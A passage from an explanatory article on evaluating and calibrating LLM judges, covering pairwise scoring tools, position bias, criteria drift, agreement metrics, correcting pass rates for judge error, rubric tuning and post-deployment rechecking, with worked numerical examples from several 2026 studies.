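| Choose a distribution | Each score adds a penalty for having too many or too few items |
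| Remove a criterion | Comparisons that cited it no longer count |
| Add a criterion | The judge checks every item for it |

Users can also type a request, which a language model turns into these steps for them to approve. For instance, a clinician might write that only unresponsive patients should get a 4. The plan would fix every unresponsive patient's score at 4 and limit the rest to scores from 1 to 3.

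Correcting one item can move others. If the clinician drags X to 4 in the small example, the lowest penalty now requires Z to be 4 too, because the judge called X and Z equal. The change spreads through these comparisons, not through a rule about symptoms. If the judge had never compared X with Z, and no chain of other comparisons linked them closely, Z might stay where it was even if both had the same injuries.

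In the published algorithm, adding a criterion makes it available for rules but leaves the comparisons unchanged, so no score changes until the user writes a rule or correction that relies on it. For example, a surgeon who adds "age" because blood loss is more dangerous for children would still have to say how age should affect the score.

### Results on three tasks

Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a scoring prompt to improve its results. Both received the same kinds of information about 86 patients, 500 school essays and 500 products that might match a search for an upholstered bed. The table shows the percentage of scores that exactly matched the experts'. The last row, which is not in the study, shows the result of giving every item the most common score, according to the distributions in the study's prompts.

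| Information | Patients: GEPA | Patients: Attune | Essays: GEPA | Essays: Attune | Products: GEPA | Products: Attune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 36 | 60 | 12 | 18 | 54 | 56 |
| One example per score | 46 | 63 | 31 | 43 | 54 | 57 |
| Correct distribution | 44 | 58 | 46 | 61 | 52 | 64 |
| Scoring rules | 78 | 86 | 41 | 58 | 56 | 62 |
| Same score for every item | 38 | 38 | 52 | 52 | 46 | 46 |

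Attune did better in all 12 comparisons. But on essays, its first two results were worse than giving every essay a 4, as were all of GEPA's. Attune's accuracy on essays rose from 18% to 61% when it was given the number of essays that should get each score. This suggests that it ranked the essays reasonably well but put the cutoffs between scores in the wrong places, as one would expect from a method based on comparisons.

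For patients, the largest improvement came from the scoring rules, which raised GEPA from 36% to 78%, so much of the original problem was that the prompt didn't explain its scale. Attune's further eight-point lead is harder to interpret, because the researchers translated the rules into Attune's criteria by hand, while GEPA had no such help. For example, they changed "Needs attention within 60 minutes" to "airway, breathing, circulation compromises".

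The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of comparisons from that of constraints. A program could rank the items by ordinary pointwise scores and assign levels to match the correct distribution, much as the last stage of RULERS does. If that did as well as Attune, the comparisons would be unnecessary.

Pairwise comparisons also require many LLM calls. Chopra and colleagues say that Attune compares 25% of all pairs, but their formula for *n* items, *n*(*n* + 1)/4, gives about half of all pairs. For 500 essays, that is 62,625 comparisons, while scoring each essay once takes 500 calls.

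### Are the comparisons guarded against order effects?

Attune's scores depend on a single verdict for each pair of candidates, and many judges change such verdicts when the two candidates swap places. Chopra and colleagues mention this weakness in their review of earlier work but describe no protection against it in Attune, such as a swap test or a random order.

The harm from position bias would depend on how the program orders each pair. If the order were random, the bias would mostly add noise, and each item takes part in enough comparisons to average some of it out. If the program always showed the two items in file order, a judge that favours the first slot would raise the scores of early items and lower those of late ones.

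Nothing on the screen would reveal this. A judge that always picked the earlier item would rank item 1 above item 2, item 2 above item 3, and item 1 above item 3. Those verdicts are consistent, so the program would find scores that contradict few of them, and the judge would give a sensible reason for each one.

Comparing judges doesn't settle the matter either. When four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1, judged the same pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.63 for patients, 0.40 for products and only 0.23 for essays. If all four saw each pair in the same order, any position bias they share would have raised these figures.

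Randomizing the order would take no extra computation, and running a few hundred pairs in both orders would show how much order affects the verdicts. Recording a tie whenever the two orders disagree would be riskier in Attune than elsewhere. Ties have twice the weight of wins, so a strongly biased judge would produce many ties and pull many different items towards the same score.

### How experts used Attune

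Eight people, including an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants, each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes on a task from their own field. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4.0 out of 5. The study didn't compare Attune with another tool or measure whether the participants' corrections made the scores more accurate.

Participants typically read a few items at each score, checked the criteria once and then spent most of their time on corrections. Five added one or two criteria, five deleted between one and three, and participants rarely returned to the list. The criteria seem to have drifted less than in the EvalGen study. Attune's criteria may have been better because they came from the items, or participants may have stopped questioning a list that looked complete. Most of EvalGen's users changed their minds even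 though they also liked the criteria it suggested.

One observation supports the less flattering explanation. When participants added a criterion and the judge found that no item met it, they took this as a sign that the original list was exhaustive. But the quality that every item lacks may be what is wrong with them. If none of the essays answers an obvious objection, comparing two of them reveals no difference on that point, so the criterion never appears. The dietitians and teachers in the staged study added many of their criteria to address this kind of omission.

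The experts also disagreed about how criteria should combine. The surgeon wanted rules that depend on the situation, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant wanted a point system that would, for example, add two points for a personal reflection and subtract one for each grammatical error. Attune's rules handle the surgeon's conditions better than the teaching assistant's point system.

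### What drift means for earlier grades and fixed labels

If a user's criteria change halfway through grading, the earlier grades reflect a standard the user no longer holds. Suppose a participant in the EvalGen study grades 40 outputs, requiring every entry to be a proper noun in the first 20 but only most entries in the last 20. The participant fails eight of the first 20, five of them for a single stray entry, and three of the last 20. A check that applies the new standard perfectly fails only six of these 11 outputs, so its coverage appears to be 55%. EvalGen might then select a worse check that partly matches the old standard. If the participant regrades the five outputs with a single stray entry, the correct check's coverage rises to 100%.

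EvalGen lets users change earlier grades, and several participants did. One participant instead twice failed outputs they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with their previous grades. This makes the grades look more reliable but moves them further from what the person wants. A tool could reduce both problems by storing the version of the criteria behind each grade and, when the criteria change, showing the user which earlier outputs are affected.

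Drift also complicates the usual way of testing a judge, which treats human labels as fixed. Shankar and colleagues even question whether there is a true set of labels for a tool to discover. The staged study suggests that the problem is limited to some criteria. Dietitians could set limits for sugar and fibre before reading any answers, and those limits are unlikely to change with the next chatbot. The dietitians' views on clarity and layout emerged only as they read answers. Labels for criteria that can be set in advance can probably be used for years, while labels for tone or presentation may need review whenever the outputs change.

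Even labels for objective tasks can need revision. In the RubricCraft audit, the AI reviewers concluded that the benchmark's reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. Attempts at those tasks had already conflicted with the rubric, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. A judge that correctly disagreed with one of these references would have lost marks.

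## Checking and tuning a judge against human labels

Human labels show how often a judge is right and what kind of mistakes it makes. For the shop's chatbot, a full check could go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real replies, including replies that the current judge passes. A sample of failed replies alone can't show what the judge misses.
2. Have at least two people mark each reply pass or fail independently, and give a short reason for every fail.
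3. Measure how well they agree. If agreement is low, discuss the disputed replies, revise the criterion and label again. This is also the time to deal with criteria drift.
4. Split the labelled replies into a development set and a test set.
5. Run the judge on the development set and read both kinds of error, the good replies it failed and the bad replies it passed.
6. Revise the judge prompt and repeat step 5 until the results stop improving.
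7. Run the final judge once on the test set and report that result.

If the shop revises the prompt after seeing the test result, the test set has become development data and the shop needs a new one. Related items also belong in the same set. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) keep all summaries of an article together so that no article appears in both sets.

A random sample may contain too few bad outputs to study. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers Netflix's judges, which check one-sentence explanations of why the service recommends a title. The researchers therefore added expert-written failures and model-generated borderline cases, so that about 54% of their 900 labelled explanations were failures. A judge's accuracy on this set does not measure its accuracy on ordinary explanations,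 where failures are much rarer.

### When most outputs are good

Suppose the shop's test set has 200 replies, and people passed 180 of them. One judge passes everything. Another makes a real attempt:

| | Passes everything | Real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed (recall) | 180 of 180 | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Bad replies failed (specificity) | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Raw agreement with people | 90% | 89% |
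| Kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Raw agreement is slightly higher for the useless judge. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google warned about this problem in guidance on auditing LLM judges and recommends metrics that correct for chance. Norman and colleagues write that people still rely on raw agreement to validate judges in practice. They also found that a judge's rank among the 21 they studied could shift by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a good published score is a poor substitute for labels from the task at hand.

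Kappa tells the two judges apart, but a developer also needs recall and specificity to see which errors a judge makes.

When failures are very rare, most of a judge's flags can be false even if it wrongly flags only a small share of good outputs. If one message in 10,000 is bad, and a judge catches every bad message but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, a million messages will produce 100 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports a case from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, where only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The company made the rubrics less strict, chose a suitable model for each judge, and flagged a message only if it failed every one of several repeated runs. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%.

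All 21 judges still caught every case in a set of synthetic, egregious failures. This test is a sensible safeguard, but it is weak evidence that the judges catch subtler failures, which a softer rubric and a unanimity rule are most likely to miss.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

The shop now runs the second judge on 5,000 new replies, and it passes 76% of them. The true share of good replies is probably different, because the judge fails some good replies and passes some bad ones. If *π* is the true share, *R* the recall and *S* the specificity, the expected pass rate is

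$$p = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-S)$$

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

$$\pi = \frac{p + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

With the shop's figures, this is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. An estimated 80% of the new replies are good, compared with 90% in the test set.

The denominator is the fraction of a change in quality that appears in the judge's pass rate, and it is smaller for weaker judges. At 0.70, a ten-point drop in quality lowers the pass rate by only seven points. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. At exactly 96% and 25%, the denominator is 0.21, and a ten-point drop would lower the pass rate by about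 two points. For the judge that passes everything, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

The corrected figure is also uncertain because *R* and *S* are themselves estimates. The shop estimated specificity from only 20 bad replies, and 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true specificity from about 58% to 92%. If only specificity varied, the share of good replies would be 71% at the low end of that range and 83% at the high end. With the sampling error in recall and in the pass rate included, the 95% margin is about seven points either way. Judging 50,000 replies instead of 5,000 would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

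If people labelled 200 of the new replies directly, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, which is smaller than the judge's. The judge therefore saves no labour when the shop needs only a single estimate. It becomes worthwhile when the shop can reuse the same labels for many batches or needs a verdict on every reply.

Reusing the labels assumes that recall and specificity stay the same. A new chatbot that makes subtler mistakes would lower the judge's specificity, and the formula would overstate the chatbot's quality. The Netflix benchmark would also be a poor source for *R* and *S*, since its cases are harder than ordinary ones.

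AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tests a more elaborate correction, a regression that estimates the judges' biases from five sets of human-labelled outputs, which took about 200 hours to label. The regression's largest error was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the 14 judges. A simpler rule, which rejects an output if at least four of the 14 judges do, had a largest error of 2.8%. This rule is nearly the opposite of MagicSchool's unanimity rule because AICET's judges missed most errors, while MagicSchool's raised too many false alarms. Both groups needed human labels to find out which rule suited their judges.

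### Revising and testing on the same items

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows why a judge needs checking and how easily the check can go wrong. The team built an AI facilitator that either speaks or stays silent at each turn of an online discussion among three people. A language model keeps revising the facilitator's instructions, and an LLM judge compares the moves that the old and new instructions produce.

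With the first prompt, the judge's agreement with people was only 0.29 (kappa). The prompt's flaws carried over into the facilitator's instructions. The clearest example was a rule to intervene after a fixed number of turns, which no human annotator had endorsed.

To improve the judge, the researchers had 20 people vote on 50 pairs of moves, with four votes per pair. They studied where the judge and the people differed and concluded that people first considered how the discussion was going. The revised prompt therefore requires the judge to classify the discussion as productive, stalled, confused or one of three other states before assessing either move. It also caps the score for certain faults. For example, a message that misdescribes the discussion can get at most 2 out of 5 for content.

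Kappa rose to 0.70, with 80% raw agreement. However, the researchers apparently used these 50 items both to revise the prompt and to test it, since the description of the judge mentions no others. They did keep separate conversations for testing the facilitator.

The judge agreed with people on every item where at least three of the four voters chose the same move, so all ten of its mismatches were on items where the vote was split evenly. Perfect agreement on the clear cases could mean that the prompt is very good, or that the researchers had fitted it to those cases. Even without any fitting, 40 matches out of 50 would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 67% to 89%. Testing the judge on another 50 labelled items would have been easy and useful.

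### When the labellers disagree

The facilitation judge matched an individual person's vote 66% of the time, while two people matched each other only 47% of the time. This comparison favours anything that predicts the majority, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the judge is better than a person. For example, if the vote on an item is three to one, a judge that picks the majority's choice matches three of the four votes (75%), while only three of the six possible pairs of voters agree (50%).

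*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found the same distortion in scores. On one measure of answer quality, the correlation between judges and individual raters was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two raters. Comparing the judges with the average of three raters raised their correlation to 0.519, so they would have appeared to outperform people. A fairer method is to set one rater aside and compare both that rater and the judge with the average of the others.

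Disagreement among labelers also affects which items are scored. Han and Kim used doctors' labels for medical conversations and excluded ties, which removed about 18% of the test items from the comparison with people. This is hard to avoid when a metric needs a single right answer, but the result covers only cases where most doctors agreed. A developer could report the disputed items separately, since a judge that is confident about them may be applying a standard that people don't share.

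### Tuning a rubric with labels and reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose it fails one of the shop's replies for being curt, and a person failed it for omitting the deadline. The labels match, so comparing labels alone won't reveal the problem. But the judge will probably also fail curt replies that do give the deadline.

Kong and colleagues built a method called Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning to catch such cases. It tunes the rubric for one criterion at a time:

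1. The judge gives each labelled explanation a verdict and a reason.
2. Where the judge and the human both chose "fail", a second model checks whether their reasons agree.
3. A third model reads the wrong verdicts and the mismatched reasons, and rewrites the rubric.
4. The program repeats the process and keeps the version that does best on a separate validation set.

It measures "best" by a weighted score:

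$$s = 3 \times \text{specificity} + \text{recall} + \text{RA}$$

RA is the share of all human-failed explanations that the judge also fails for the same reason. A rubric with a specificity of 0.80, a recall of 0.90 and an RA of 0.60 would score 3.90. A revision with 0.84, 0.82 and 0.62 would score 3.96 and replace it, even though the judge would reject eight more of every 100 good explanations. This trade-off makes sense at Netflix, because a rejected explanation goes back to the generating model for another attempt, while a bad one that passes can reach members. The generating model uses the judge's reason to fix the explanation, so a wrong reason directly harms the next attempt.

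The researchers compared the method with a version that used only the verdicts. They tested both on held-out explanations for three criteria, with eight random splits of the data:

| Criterion | Effect of including reasons |
|---|---|
| 1 | Larger gain in specificity, but lower recall |
| 2 | No clear difference; the original rubric already did very well |
| 3 | Gains in specificity and agreement on reasons, while the version without reasons made no progress |

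This is good evidence that reasons can help when a rubric has room for improvement, although it comes from three confidential criteria at one company. Kong and colleagues didn't compare their method with general prompt optimizers such as GEPA. The model that compares reasons may be a weak point, because it supplies both the training signal and part of the score. However, its verdicts matched trained raters' verdicts 98.6% of the time in a check on 300 pairs of reasons, and specificity doesn't depend on it.

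Netflix also ran a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members, in which the explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the judge contributed.

### Writing rubrics without labels

Labels and written reasons are expensive. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, present a method that generates a rubric for each task without any human labels. It needs sample answers from a strong model and a weak one, and it relies on how often each model's answers meet a criterion *c*:

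$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong model} - \text{pass rate of weak model}$$

A language model first drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average *e*. The program then adds useful criteria from the rejected drafts, and adds criteria for any part of the task that has none. It also has a model write a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might miss, and another answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer looks for defects in the bad answer and omissions in the other, and these become new criteria. Finally, the program removes criteria that evasive or weak answers could satisfy, and any with an *e* below −0.10.

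That last rule assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in every respect that matters. Suppose a criterion requires a brief answer, and 40% of the strong model's answers meet it compared with 67% of the weak model's. The program would remove the criterion, even if experts consider brevity important and the strong model is too wordy.

Tkachenko and colleagues checked the generated rubrics against expert-written ones by ranking eight new answers per task with each. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.364 for the selected draft, 0.408 after one round of additions and removals, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. Simply merging all five drafts reached 0.402, but with 103 criteria per task instead of 32.

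The improvement is real, but the agreement is still modest. GPT-5 mini applied both rubrics, so any general preference it has, such as one for polished answers, could raise the correlation. Its verdicts on single criteria agreed with those of experts at a kappa of 0.58. On a fifth benchmark, which has human preferences instead of rubrics, Rubricon picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time and the best alternative method did so 59.3% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

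Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. Their results support using experts for this. When non-experts relabelled 367 items, their kappa with the expert labels was 0.28, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 mini on the same items.

### Making judges agree with one another

Suppose the shop has no labels, but several judges disagree about whether its chatbot's replies are complete. Some require a reply about an exchange to say who pays for postage, and others don't. Rewriting the criterion to settle the question would make the judges agree more, but it might require postage details that the shop's staff never cared about.

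Han and Kim tested how this works in practice. They recorded their hypotheses and statistical tests before running the evaluation, in their own version-controlled record rather than an external registry. Five judges scored news summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench and conversations from USR Topical-Chat. Three judges were Claude models, and the other two were small models from OpenAI and Google.

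An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into clauses. The program then used a fifth of the data to find the clauses the judges disagreed on most often. After seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons, the editor rewrote up to five of these clauses per quality. Where possible, it added examples that the judges had unanimously passed or failed. A further stage was meant to assign simple clauses to ordinary programs, but the editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable for the four available programs.

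Rewriting any clause might raise agreement, so a control condition was essential. In it, the editor rewrote the same number of clauses by the same method, but the program drew them at random from those it had not selected. The table shows the nine planned comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Judges' alpha, compared with original rubric | Judges' alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
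|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses produced a clear increase in agreement among the judges, and the control shows that the choice of clauses mattered. Their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, though the interval includes both a small loss and a gain of about 0.02 in Kendall's tau.

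The other two datasets, USR and HealthBench, showed no effect by the study's standards, which required alpha to rise by at least 0.05. The USR increase was smaller than that, and neither it nor the apparent loss of human agreement on HealthBench was significant after correction for nine tests. The HealthBench test was also weak because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, which would have needed a very large change to move the overall figure by 0.05.

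The absolute figures for SummEval add some detail:

| Rubric | Alpha between judges | Tau with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Split, disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, other clauses rewritten (control) | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten once as a whole | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| G-Eval prompts | 0.541 | 0.506 |

The rubric with by far the highest agreement between judges has the second-lowest agreement with experts. The differences in tau are small, and the gap of 0.022 between the rewritten rubric and the control is borderline significant. But the control also scored higher on the other two datasets, so there is no sign that choosing clauses by disagreement improves agreement with humans.

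However, the comparison with the original rubric combines two changes. Splitting the rubric into clauses seems to have lowered tau slightly, and rewriting the disputed clauses recovered part of the loss. Rewriting them may therefore have helped a little, but rewriting the undisputed clauses helped at least as much.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This seems right, since disagreement can reveal that the shop's criterion is unclear about postage, but only the shop knows whether postage matters.

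One of their preliminary checks shows that some disagreements arise even when the judge interprets the criterion correctly. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up of such questions failed this requirement, but then marked the criterion as met. A clearer output format might fix this error, but defining "follow-up question" more precisely would not.

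### How judges can share a standard that people don't

Mukherjee and colleagues offer an explanation for agreement of this kind. Part of their study covers 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Quality | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
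|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Absence of hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

For linguistic acceptability, LLM judges agree with each other as much as people agree with each other, but a judge and a person agree only 58% as much. If the judges were just noisy versions of the human raters, they would agree with people about as well as they agree with each other.

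A constructed example shows what could produce these numbers. Suppose that answers vary in accuracy (*A*) and polish (*P*), which are unrelated, and that each rater adds random noise (*ε*). All of these have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People's scores *H* and judges' scores *J* are

$$H = 0.60A + 0.80\varepsilon \qquad J = 0.35A + 0.49P + 0.80\varepsilon$$

The correlation between two raters is the sum of the products of their weights on each factor they share. It is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 for two people and 0.35² + 0.49² = 0.36 for two judges. For a judge and a person, it is 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, because the person gives polish no weight.

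Averaging more judges reduces noise but doesn't remove their shared preference for polish. The average of a very large panel of judges would correlate with one person's scores at 0.35, compared with 0.60 for an equally large panel of people. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that combining judges moved the scores towards what the judges had in common, not towards the human scores.

The mismatch between two raters can be measured as an angle. Each rater's scores are treated as a vector, with the rater's average subtracted from every score, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is the correlation between the raters. Identical rankings with proportional gaps give 0°, and unrelated scores give 90°. For linguistic acceptability, the judges were 75.4° from the average of two people's scores, while a third person was 64.4° from it. For task quality, the angles were 60.7° for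 the judges and 56.4° for the third person. Additional training on human labels, tested on a separate set of health questions, made the judges use more of the scale but barely changed the angle.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that judges can match people when a quality is verifiable but not when it is subjective. The pattern is plausible, but it is based on three qualities, and they class only one of them, task quality, as verifiable. Their classification is also debatable, because whether an answer contains invented facts is not a matter of taste. The judges may have done badly on that quality because they lacked the local knowledge to check.

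### Rechecking a judge after deployment

Google's guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, also recommends scoring each output with at least two different models and comparing the results, partly to catch declining quality without immediate human review. Growing disagreement would be a useful warning, but continued agreement among judges is weak reassurance. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This keeps near-duplicate judges from dominating a panel, but it can't reveal a standard that all the judges share.

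The guidance also recommends scoring the same output repeatedly, on the theory that large swings in the score indicate an ambiguous rubric. The choice of judge may also cause such swings. In Han and Kim's study, repeated runs with the same SummEval rubric gave different scores 2% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25% of the time for GPT-6 Luna.

During each week of its experiments, Netflix had at least three raters label each of about 300 explanations, including some the judge had rejected. It tested the judge on these new labels before adding them to the data for future tuning. Netflix compared the judge and each rater against the majority label, and the judge triggered an alert if it fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure.

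This rule adapts to difficult samples, on which people also disagree more, but it is lenient. If three raters score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82, their average is 0.89 and their standard deviation is about 0.066, so a judge passes with 0.76. With three raters, the threshold is always below the lowest of their scores, unless all three score the same. Careless labelling would lower the threshold further. The judge never triggered an alert during the five-week experiment, so the automatic retuning that should follow an alert is untested in live use.

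The raters' comments were at least as useful as the statistics. Raters noted that some explanations met every criterion but were still confusing, and that some comparisons between stand-up comedians ignored large cultural differences. When a problem recurred, Netflix's experts revised the labelling guidelines, which serve as instructions for the raters and the starting point for the judge's rubrics.
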